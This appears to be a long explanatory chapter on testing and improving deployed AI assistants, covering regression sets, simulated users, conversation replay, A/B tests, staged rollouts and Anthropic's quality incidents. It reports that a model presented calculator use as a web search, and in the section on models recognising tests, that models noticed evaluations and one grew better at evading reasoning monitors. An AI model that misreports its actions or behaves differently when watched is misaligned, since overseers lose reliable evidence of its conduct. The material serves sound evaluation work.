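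*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that needs neither a reward model nor a corrected reply. It uses the model's own ability to understand a complaint. Suppose someone asks for an email to a colleague, the model opens with "Hey", and the user then asks for something more formal. The software calculates how likely the model was to write each token of its reply given the conversation so far. It then repeats the calculation with the user's next message added as a hint, and compares the two:

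*A* = log [ P(token | conversation, next message) / P(token | conversation) ]

If the hint lowers the probability of "Hey" from 30% to 3%, *A* is log 0.1, or about −2.3. Training then makes the model less likely to open such an email with "Hey" when it has no hint. Tokens that the hint makes more likely have a positive *A*, and training reinforces them. This method can penalise a single informal word and leave the rest of the reply almost unchanged, whereas a thumbs-down applies to the whole reply.

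The researchers trained four small open models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations, which earlier work had selected because they contained signs of feedback. They also trained one of the models on the same number of WildChat conversations chosen at random. The results for the two Qwen3 models, which have 4 and 8 billion weights, were:

| Test | Qwen3-4B, before → after | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
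|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.4 |

The larger model improved on every test when it learned from the selected conversations. The smaller one improved a lot on general requests but became slightly worse at maths and coding. The larger model also became slightly worse at both when it learned from random conversations. The other two models, both versions of Olmo 3, mostly made small gains. The researchers suggest that the method works best with models that can already interpret complaints well.

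By contrast, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Stored conversations can be useful for training even when the assistant's replies are poor, provided that the method learns from users' reactions to them.

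But a user's reaction may also make a model worse. The researchers warn that people could use follow-up messages to reward evasive or misleading replies, and that the method can't distinguish such pressure from an honest correction. They suggest adding principles to the hint to guide how the model interprets feedback. If everybody shares one model, one person's request for a formal email also slightly changes the emails that others get.

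Giving each user a separately trained model would avoid this, and the researchers tested the idea with simulated users. One preferred short, casual replies that a beginner could understand. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges, more than 95%. The same small model played the user and judged the replies, so real people would probably be less consistent and harder to please.

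In another run, the researchers reversed the simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, and the model soon gave up the style it had learned. This offers a way to undo a habit without returning to old weights. But it worked because the simulated user began to object to the old style, and real users wouldn't object to a habit they enjoy or don't notice.

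## Testing the change before users see it

Offline evaluation means testing a new version on stored or simulated conversations before real users see it. The travel team can do this in an afternoon, and nobody misses a flight if the assistant gets a date wrong. The team wants to know whether the change fixed the fault and whether it broke anything that used to work.

### Old failures as permanent tests

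A regression set is a collection of cases that a team reruns on every new version to catch old faults that return. Each case contains a conversation up to the point where the assistant once went wrong, and a check on what the assistant does next. For the traveller who wrote "5/6", a few lines of code can check that the assistant either books 5 June or asks which date the traveller means. The set should also include conversations that went well.

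Suppose the set holds 200 cases, of which the old version passes 180 (90%) and the new one 186 (93%). Case by case, the new version fixed 14 failures and broke 8 cases that used to pass. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 22 changed results would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8, in either direction, is

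2 × [C(22, 14) + C(22, 15) + … + C(22, 22)] / 2^22 ≈ 0.29

where C(22, *k*) is the number of ways in which *k* of 22 tosses can come up heads. Two equally good versions would differ by this much 29% of the time, so the team has little evidence of an improvement. If the new version went on fixing and breaking cases at the same rates, the team would need roughly 550 cases for the gain to pass the usual 5% threshold.

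If the new version had instead fixed six failures and broken nothing, the percentages would again be 90% and 93%, but the probability would be only 3%. Distinguishing the two situations requires a paired comparison, which looks at both versions' results on each case, because the overall percentages are the same. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, likens the unpaired method to comparing marks from exams set in different years, where the higher mark may only reflect easier questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends analysing the score differences on each question.

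Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a case may pass on one run and fail on the next. Wang splits the uncertainty accordingly:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between runs

Running each case several times and averaging the results reduces the variance between runs, which Wang found was usually the larger part of the total variance in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 percentage points before an unpaired test detects the difference. Pairing the results by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging doesn't correct for a narrow choice of questions.

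Reruns matter especially in a regression set, because most cases were added because the assistant failed them. Suppose the old version gets a certain request wrong half the time. If the request is added after one of those failures, even an identical version will appear to fix it half the time. The team should therefore rerun the old version alongside the new one instead of relying on the stored failures.

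Cases that resemble each other also make a result look more certain than it is. If the 200 cases are 40 requests, each worded five ways, a version that mishandles one request may fail all five wordings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by treating all wordings of a question as one unit when estimating uncertainty. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

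Somebody should read the eight broken cases regardless of the statistics. If one of them contains a wrong date that looks right, the team may want to hold the release even if the total has gone up. If a model grades the cases, the team also has to compare its grades with human grades for both versions.

A regression set covers only failures someone has already noticed. OpenAI's offline tests, for instance, missed the flattery in its April 2025 update. Most test cases also check a single reply, whereas a task such as making a booking takes several turns.

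### Simulated customers

Developers often test whole conversations by having a second language model play the user. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer receives written instructions with a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and talks to the agent until the matter is settled. The agent has a database, tools for changing it and a set of company policies. The test has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline.

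Software then checks the outcome. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent passes if its replies contain all the information the customer needed and the final database matches the one correct outcome. The conversation can take any course, so the developers don't have to script it.

Seshadri and colleagues kept the same agent, based on GPT-4o, and changed only the model that simulated the customer. On the shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A team that switched to a newer simulator between two tests could mistake a difference like this for an improvement in its assistant.

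The researchers then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen to range from those at which the agent always failed with a simulated customer to those at which it always succeeded. American participants succeeded in 45.2% of their conversations, compared with an average of 50% in simulation, but the differences were larger on some groups of tasks and went in opposite directions. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks with no successes in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation. The simulated rates came from five runs per task, too few to show that a task is impossible, so chance may explain part of the gap on the hardest tasks.

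The simulation also represented some people better than others. The success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated and real results differed by an average of 11.7 points across difficulty levels for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

A larger comparison, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used all 165 tasks, 451 people and 31 simulators. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most of the general-purpose models made easier customers, and with some of them success reached 77.8%. The researchers compared what the two kinds of customer wrote:

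| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to object less when the agent went wrong. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which examined 1,000 real conversations from 16 fields, likewise found that simulated users rarely reproduce the misunderstandings that real ones cause. This could easily hide the travel team's original fault. A simulated traveller told to fly on 5 June will probably write "5 June", and the assistant will book the right date. To expose the fault, the team has to put "5/6" in the instructions or start the simulation from messages that real travellers sent.

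Telling the simulator to act more human does not reliably make it more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The human participants also judged whether the agent had succeeded. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check as successful, and 33% of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement arises because the check accepts only one outcome, although a customer may be happy with another. People can also overlook a wrong database entry, so their judgment isn't always better than the check's. The participants were also paid to act out a task, so they didn't face the real consequences of a mistake, such as a missed flight.

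### Ranking versions with simulated users

A simulator that overrates every version of an assistant might still rank them correctly, which is often all a team needs. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested simulators of people using search systems and found almost no correlation (0.09) between how well a simulator passed for human and how well it ranked the systems.

Simulated users need to be more realistic when a team wants to know how good a system is in absolute terms, not just how it ranks against others. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulator's relevance judgements ranked search systems much as expert assessors did, even without a persona. But on turns where real users found nothing relevant, a simulator that relied on prompting found something relevant 57% of the time. Fine-tuning the simulator made its sessions hard to distinguish from real ones, which none of the prompts tried had done, and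 gave more accurate estimates of how well real users would fare.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and designs. They used each simulator to rank nine agents, then compared that ranking with one based on real users' reactions. The best simulator reached a rank agreement (Kendall's τ) of 0.67, which, if there are no ties, corresponds to 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The simulator that behaved most like real users overall scored 0.44, or 26 pairs.

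One reason for the errors is that simulated users approve work they should reject. In one session, a person asked for a video channel's name, logo, banner and description. When the researchers replayed the task, one agent delivered the image files and another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". The researchers also deliberately introduced ten faults into simulators, such as favouring one agent or accepting broken work. None of the four existing methods for assessing simulators detected more than six of them.

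Simulated users are good for finding crashes, loops and policy violations across thousands of conversations, but weaker at deciding which of two similar versions is better. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest running the full set of tasks with simulators, then having people complete a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can test a candidate model on real users' conversations instead of invented ones. They cut a stored conversation just after one of the user's messages, have the model write the next reply, and check it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes doing this with recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it. Because the conversations are sampled at random, the share of bad replies is also a forecast of how often they will occur after release.

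Unlike a random sample, a set of difficult cases can't be used to estimate how often an assistant will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI builds some of its tests from situations that its earlier models handled poorly, and notes in its documentation for GPT-5.4 that the error rates on them don't represent average traffic. Likewise, the travel team's score of 93% on its regression set of old failures doesn't mean that 7% of bookings will go wrong.

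In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked the forecasts against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

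The forecasts were most useful when a behaviour became much more or less common. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the tests built from difficult cases. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates had hardly changed, which makes that assumption hard to improve on.

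Replay can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 repeatedly used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues later found this fault by running an automated audit on replayed conversations, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. It was the only new fault of its kind in the period, so this result is little evidence of how many others the audit would catch.

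The forecast was least accurate for the same habit. Replay predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Much of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real service, and much less from changes in what people asked. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

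Replay is harder when the assistant acts on the world. The travel team can't let a test version book real flights, so it needs a stand-in for the booking software. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate tool results in 120,000 sessions with OpenAI's coding agent. They then gave a second model pairs of sessions, one real and one imitated, and had it pick the real one. At first, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only connections, that figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

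The recorded user cannot react to the new reply. In the stored conversation, the old version books 6 May and the traveller answers "no, June". The new version asks "Do you mean 5 June?", so the recorded answer no longer fits. The team learns that the assistant asks the question, but not whether travellers answer it or give up. Replay therefore could not have predicted the drop in completed bookings. OpenAI also generates only one reply per conversation. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve its forecasts, but those forecasts concern faults visible in a single reply.

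Outside researchers seldom have access to private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts are still accurate enough to give outsiders a rough idea of a model's faults.

### Models that recognise a test

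All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same in tests as it does with users. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and sometimes told the testers so. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse with users.

Artificial tests are easy to spot. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each traditional test. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the traditional test conversations recognizable.

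A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider this unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. In tests of whether it would deceive its developers, 26.8% of samples contained such remarks, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Training can make the problem worse. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 with scenarios very similar to some used in the model's training. The share of these scenarios in which the model remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the course of post-training.

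Later models have not shown a steady trend. According to Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found such remarks in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, Apollo found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. A low figure can mean that the model didn't recognise the test, or that it didn't write the thought down. In November 2026, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested, as Mowshowitz notes in his review. The model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

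Good test results therefore deserve less trust if the prompts look artificial. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Developers can use real conversations instead, as in replay. For situations too rare or dangerous to find in logs, *StealthEval* has a model rewrite test prompts to look like ordinary use and measures how the tested model's behaviour changes.

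The travel team's model may check dates more carefully when "Test User" wants to fly from "City A" to "City B" than it would for a real traveller. To reduce this risk, the team can replace such placeholders with plausible names and keep the spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences that travellers send.

### How test sets wear out

A test set also becomes less informative the more a team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose the travel team tries 20 prompts on its 200 cases, and none is really better than the old one. Each prompt changes 22 results at random, with fixes and breaks equally likely. A typical prompt will end up four or five cases ahead or behind. The best of the 20 will be about nine ahead, an apparent gain of more than 4 percentage points that will disappear on new cases.

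The same thing can happen on public leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In the researchers' simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for these scores, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

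If the variants differ in quality, some of that gain is real, because the company has picked a better model. But the researchers also submitted variants to the actual site and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the models were identical. If a leaderboard published every variant's score, readers could see how many variants the company had tested.

Small gaps between neighbours on a leaderboard can be due to chance even without selective reporting. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After a correction for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

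To guard against overfitting the prompt to its test cases, the travel team can split them into two sets. It uses one set freely while adjusting the prompt and holds the other back until it has chosen a version. If that version fails on the held-out cases and the team adjusts the prompt to pass them, those cases no longer count as held out, and the team needs new ones.

Each month the team can label a new random sample of recent conversations, use it for one final test, and then move the cases into the set for everyday tuning. Recent cases also reflect what travellers ask now. This matters in replay too. Williams and colleagues concluded that using only the latest conversations would probably have improved their forecasts.

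Cases that earlier versions failed stay in the regression set even when every new version passes them. They no longer help the team choose between good versions, but they take little compute to run, and a single failure shows that an old fault has returned.

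## Testing on live users, releasing and rolling back

The travel team has to show the new confirmation question to some travellers to learn whether they answer it or give up. It runs an A/B test so that fares, holidays and bad weather affect both versions alike. If the two groups of travellers differ by more than chance can explain, the new question is the likely cause.

### Designing the test

The team first decides what to randomise, and chooses travellers so that each person always gets the same version. If it randomised single messages, one version could ask a traveller to confirm the date and the other could misread the answer. Randomising whole conversations would avoid this, but someone who books twice could get both versions. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) explains that teams testing business software usually have to randomise whole customer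 accounts, because people under the same contract must have the same features. A website that can't recognise returning users may have to randomise single requests.

Before the test starts, the team writes down its length, one primary measure (here, cancellations within a day) and a few guardrail metrics, which the change need not improve but must not worsen. Suppose that out of every 1,000 travellers assigned to each version, 600 book with the old version and 30 of them cancel, while 590 book with the new version and 24 cancel. Dividing cancellations by everyone assigned to a version gives 3.0% and 2.4%. Dividing by bookings instead would make the comparison unfair, because the extra question may have changed who books, perhaps by driving away hesitant people who would have cancelled anyway.

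Completed bookings are the obvious guardrail. The developers of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, also used guardrails while working to replace three models with one. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that they set target measures before each experiment, and also tracked how many suggestions programmers accepted, dismissed or ignored, and whether people kept using the tool. Those figures would show whether a model had reached its targets by making less useful suggestions or interrupting people more often.

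The more guardrails a team has, the more false alarms it will get. If ten independent guardrails each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless changes will set off at least one. *AgentX* (2026), which describes automated experiments on a recommender system, deals with this by matching the response to the severity of the decline. A severe decline blocks the change, and a moderate one goes to a person, who can still approve the change if the gain is large enough. Some measures are only for monitoring.

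The test should run for whole weeks, because people who book on a Monday morning may differ from those who book on a Saturday night. Meta's tests of its social chatbots, for example, last seven days.

### How many people it takes

Suppose a share *p* of travellers cancel, and each version gets *n* travellers. Chance makes the observed share in one group vary with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variance of the difference between two groups is twice that, and its square root is the standard error. To pass the usual 5% threshold for significance, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing, the true difference δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, which makes 2.8 in total:

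δ = 2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.8² = 15.7, which people round up to 16:

*n* ≈ 16 · *p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

Detecting a fall in cancellations from 3.0% to 2.4% requires *n* = 16 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.006², or about 13,000 travellers per version. Detecting a fall in completed bookings from 60% to 59% requires 38,400, so the guardrail needs about three times as many people as the primary measure. If the team stops at 13,000, it will miss a real one-point fall in bookings about six times in ten. A result of "no significant harm" would then be weak evidence that bookings hadn't fallen, and the team should look at the largest fall that the data can't rule out.

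Rare reactions need far larger samples. Suppose users leave a thumbs-down on 0.1% of replies, and the team wants to detect a relative rise of 10%, to 0.11%. The difference δ is 0.0001, so

*n* ≈ 16 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0001² ≈ 1.6 million replies per version

Even this is too low, because it assumes that every reply is independent evidence. Some people press thumbs-down often and most never do, so ten replies to one person reveal less than ten replies to ten people. The design effect measures how much larger the sample has to be:

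design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ

Here *m* is the number of replies per user and ρ is the correlation between reactions from the same user. With ten replies per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the team now needs about 3 million replies per version, from about 300,000 people.

Few assistants have that much traffic. If 2,000 new travellers a day use the booking assistant, the test of completed bookings takes 38 days when the team splits them evenly, and more than six months when it cautiously gives each version only 10% of them. A one-week test on NVIDIA's employee assistant, with 800 active users a week, could reliably detect only changes of about 10 percentage points or more in a measure near 50%. A small team gets more from reading conversations and replaying old failures than from an A/B test of a subtle change.

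### Ways to get the wrong answer

Ignoring the design effect also produces more false positives. With a design effect of 1.9, the true standard error is 1.38 times the one the team calculates by treating replies as independent. Two identical versions will then appear significantly different about 15% of the time instead of 5%. The simplest remedy is to calculate one figure per person and compare those, as Copilot's developers do for most of their measures.

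Stopping early has a similar effect. Suppose the team checks the result ten times at even intervals and stops as soon as it is significant. Two identical versions then have about a 19% chance of producing a "winner", because the difference fluctuates and only has to cross the threshold at one check. The measured gain will also tend to be too large, since the test is more likely to stop when chance has inflated the difference. To avoid this, the team can wait until the planned date or use a stricter threshold at every check. With ten checks, a threshold of about 1% each time keeps the total risk of a false winner at 5%. The team should still check guardrails every day and stop a harmful test early, for example if bookings collapse, because a false alarm there only loses some time.

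People may also react to a change because it is new. They try an unfamiliar button out of curiosity, then use it less once they know what it does. The opposite happens when a change disrupts a habit. Regular customers of the travel assistant may abandon a booking the first time it asks them to confirm a date, then get used to the question. The team can check for both effects by comparing each person's first days on the new version with later days, or by looking separately at people who had never used the old version.

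Reporting only the measure that improved is misleading for the same reason as picking the best of 20 prompts on one test set. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Copilot's developers did not adjust their significance tests for the number of measures or candidate models, so an isolated gain on one of their secondary measures is weak evidence. A gain on a target they had chosen in advance is stronger evidence.

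AI agents can add to this problem by making it so easy to request another analysis. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that helps engineers retrieve and diagnose experiment results. They were surprised that its tendency to be helpful put the validity of the statistics at risk. In their design, the model chooses which procedures to run, ordinary code calculates every number, and people decide whether to launch.

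A short test can also end before the harm appears, as when a traveller discovers a wrong date only at the airport. A chatbot reply that pleases people today may serve them badly over a year, and a 2025 A/B test favoured the flattering GPT-4o update.

A rise in the average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose the new version raises completed bookings by 1 point for 95% of travellers and lowers them by 10 points for the 5% who use a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud. The average still rises by 0.45 points. With 13,000 travellers per version, about 650 on each version use a screen reader, enough to detect a fall of 8 points but not 3. The team should name such groups before the test, because searching through dozens of them afterwards would create the same problem as checking many measures.

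### Keeping some people on the old version

A holdout group is a small random share of users who keep the old version for months after everyone else gets the new one. This allows time for slow harm to appear and measures the combined effect of several releases, which separate A/B tests don't. Copilot's developers tested each new model against the one then in use, but did not directly compare the final model with the original three. Adding up the gains from each step would probably exaggerate the total, because a team releases the versions that happened to do well in testing.

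If the travel team keeps 2% of its travellers on the old version for six months, that group will include about 7,300 people. The group using the new version is so much larger that it adds almost no uncertainty, so the 16 in the formula becomes 8. The team can then detect a change in completed bookings of about 1.6 percentage points.

A holdout only partly solves the problem. It can show that people on the newer versions cancel more often, but not which of eight releases is responsible. The team also has to keep the old version working, and some groups of users are still too small to study. Some changes also shouldn't be withheld. The travel team knows that its old version books wrong dates, and leaving 7,300 people on it to improve a statistic would be hard to justify to them.

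### Experimenting without telling people

A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, discovered that the program was following an instruction to keep its plans to 40 lines. An Anthropic engineer explained that the user was one of a few thousand people in the most restrictive version of an A/B test. The engineer had hoped that with shorter plans, people would reach their usage limits less often. Early results showed little effect, and the engineer ended the test.

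The objection to such tests is that nobody asks the people in them whether they want to take part. They pay for a tool and organise their work around it, and when its behaviour changes without notice they may blame themselves. A colleague in the other test group can't reproduce the problem. The test can also affect people who have never used the assistant. If an employer screens job applications with it, two similar applicants may be treated differently because of an experiment that neither they nor the employer knows about.

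Developers can reply that they change assistants all the time, and that giving everybody an untested change at once is also an experiment, but without a comparison group. An A/B test exposes fewer people to a bad change and is more likely to show that it is bad. This is a good argument when the developers don't know which version is better and would be willing to give either one to everybody. It doesn't justify making a version worse on purpose, for example to find out how much delay users will tolerate. It also doesn't justify keeping tests secret. Telling people which version they have might change how they behave, but telling them that tests take place would do little damage to the results.

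A company can therefore announce that it runs tests, let people opt out, and offer businesses a version that stays fixed. The results may not apply to people who opt out, but the comparison is still fair because the company assigns the remaining users at random.

### Releasing in stages

An A/B test measures whether a change helps, while a staged release limits the damage if the change is broken. Both can use the same small share of traffic.

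Staff use the new version first. They will notice a crash or an absurd reply, but there are few of them and they know the product too well to use it as customers do. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000, it has only an 18% chance of appearing in 200 staff conversations. The next stage gives the new version to perhaps 5% of travellers. The fault has a 95% chance of appearing within 3,000 conversations, which takes 30 days at 5% of the travel assistant's traffic and three days at 50%. A short stage at 5% can catch frequent faults but may miss rare ones, so the team has to keep watching for them as it expands the release.

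One named person should have the authority to stop the release without calling a meeting. It helps to agree beforehand on what would trigger a stop, such as a fall of 3 points in completed bookings, because people who have worked on a change for weeks will find reasons to wait another day.

The team also needs a rollback procedure that it has tested. Restoring only the old prompt may produce a combination of prompt, weights and tools that nobody has tested. The old version must be able to continue conversations that began on the new one. A rollback doesn't correct bookings that the faulty version has already made, but if the team records the version with every booking, it can find the affected travellers and warn them.

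### Faults that users noticed first

Monitoring software finds some faults quickly, such as failed requests, which are easy to count. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) reports that requests to Claude Opus 4.5 failed at a higher rate for about two hours in total in January 2026, when badly matched server settings overloaded part of the company's infrastructure. The software does not distinguish poor answers from good ones, and Anthropic has twice taken weeks to find the causes of worse replies that users were already complaining about.

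Anthropic explained the first episode in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and the second in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which it published on 23 April 2026. Each involved three separate faults:

| Fault | Began | Fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September |
| Stray characters in replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
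| Errors in choosing the next token | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

The first fault of 2025 sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing increased the share. The hourly share peaked at 16% on 31 August.

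About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message go to the wrong server. A low misrouting rate can affect that many people because each person sends many messages. At a rate of 0.8% per message, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted, if the risks are independent. They were not independent here, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so one user could get a run of bad replies while a colleague got none.

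The other two faults arose in the last step of generation, where software picks each token using the model's probabilities. An incorrect setting on some of Google's TPU chips occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters. Engineers also rewrote the code that picks tokens and removed a workaround from December 2024, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the software that prepares programs for the chips, which sometimes discarded the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

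Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the faulty conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to match them with recent infrastructure changes and did not immediately connect them with that day's load change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company credits detailed user reports with helping it isolate the faults.

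Anthropic then developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. This matters because a regression set can pass on a test server while a customer's request goes to a faulty one. The company also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method of picking tokens with an exact but slightly slower one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who thought the remedies relied too much on evaluations. He was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single pieces of code.

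In 2026 the faults were in the product built around the model, not in the servers. Claude Code had sometimes reasoned for so long that it seemed to have frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. In its tests, this had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users soon reported that the program seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, which a team could easily have misread as satisfaction. After more complaints, the company restored the higher default.

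The change of 26 March was meant to save money for people who came back to a conversation after more than an hour. The software should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, but it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had done things. Human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and staff use all failed to catch the fault. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, happened to suppress the fault in most sessions. Experiments can therefore make the version that staff use differ from the one customers have in ways the designers did not consider.

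The 16 April instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in most final replies. It had passed weeks of internal testing, but Anthropic later ran a wider set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to have more of its staff use the exact public version. Changes that might make the model less capable will be released gradually, with a waiting period for problems to surface. In *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis*, LeadDev (2026) criticised the company for taking seven weeks to explain the decline, during which users assumed the fault was their own. It argued that developers need information during an incident. Anthropic could not have named the causes in early March,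 but it could have told people sooner that it was investigating.

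## A complete loop in practice: Meta's social chatbots

Few companies publish more than fragments of how they improve their assistants, but Meta has described a whole feedback loop. It ran the loop for over a year on social chatbots, which people talk to for company or fun. Meta measured how much people used the chatbots, because there was no completed task, such as a booked flight, to count.

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, had already tried this on a smaller scale. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained small reward models on what users did after each reply. The chatbot wrote four replies to every message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Chai gave each reward model its own group of new users for 30 days and compared them with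 a group whose chatbot had no reward model:

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Send another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first signal made conversations much longer, but the second was twice as effective at bringing people back. A reply that ends with a question, for instance, may get an answer without giving the user a reason to return the next day. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, a 2024 study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, also found that people who had very long sessions tended to have fewer of them.

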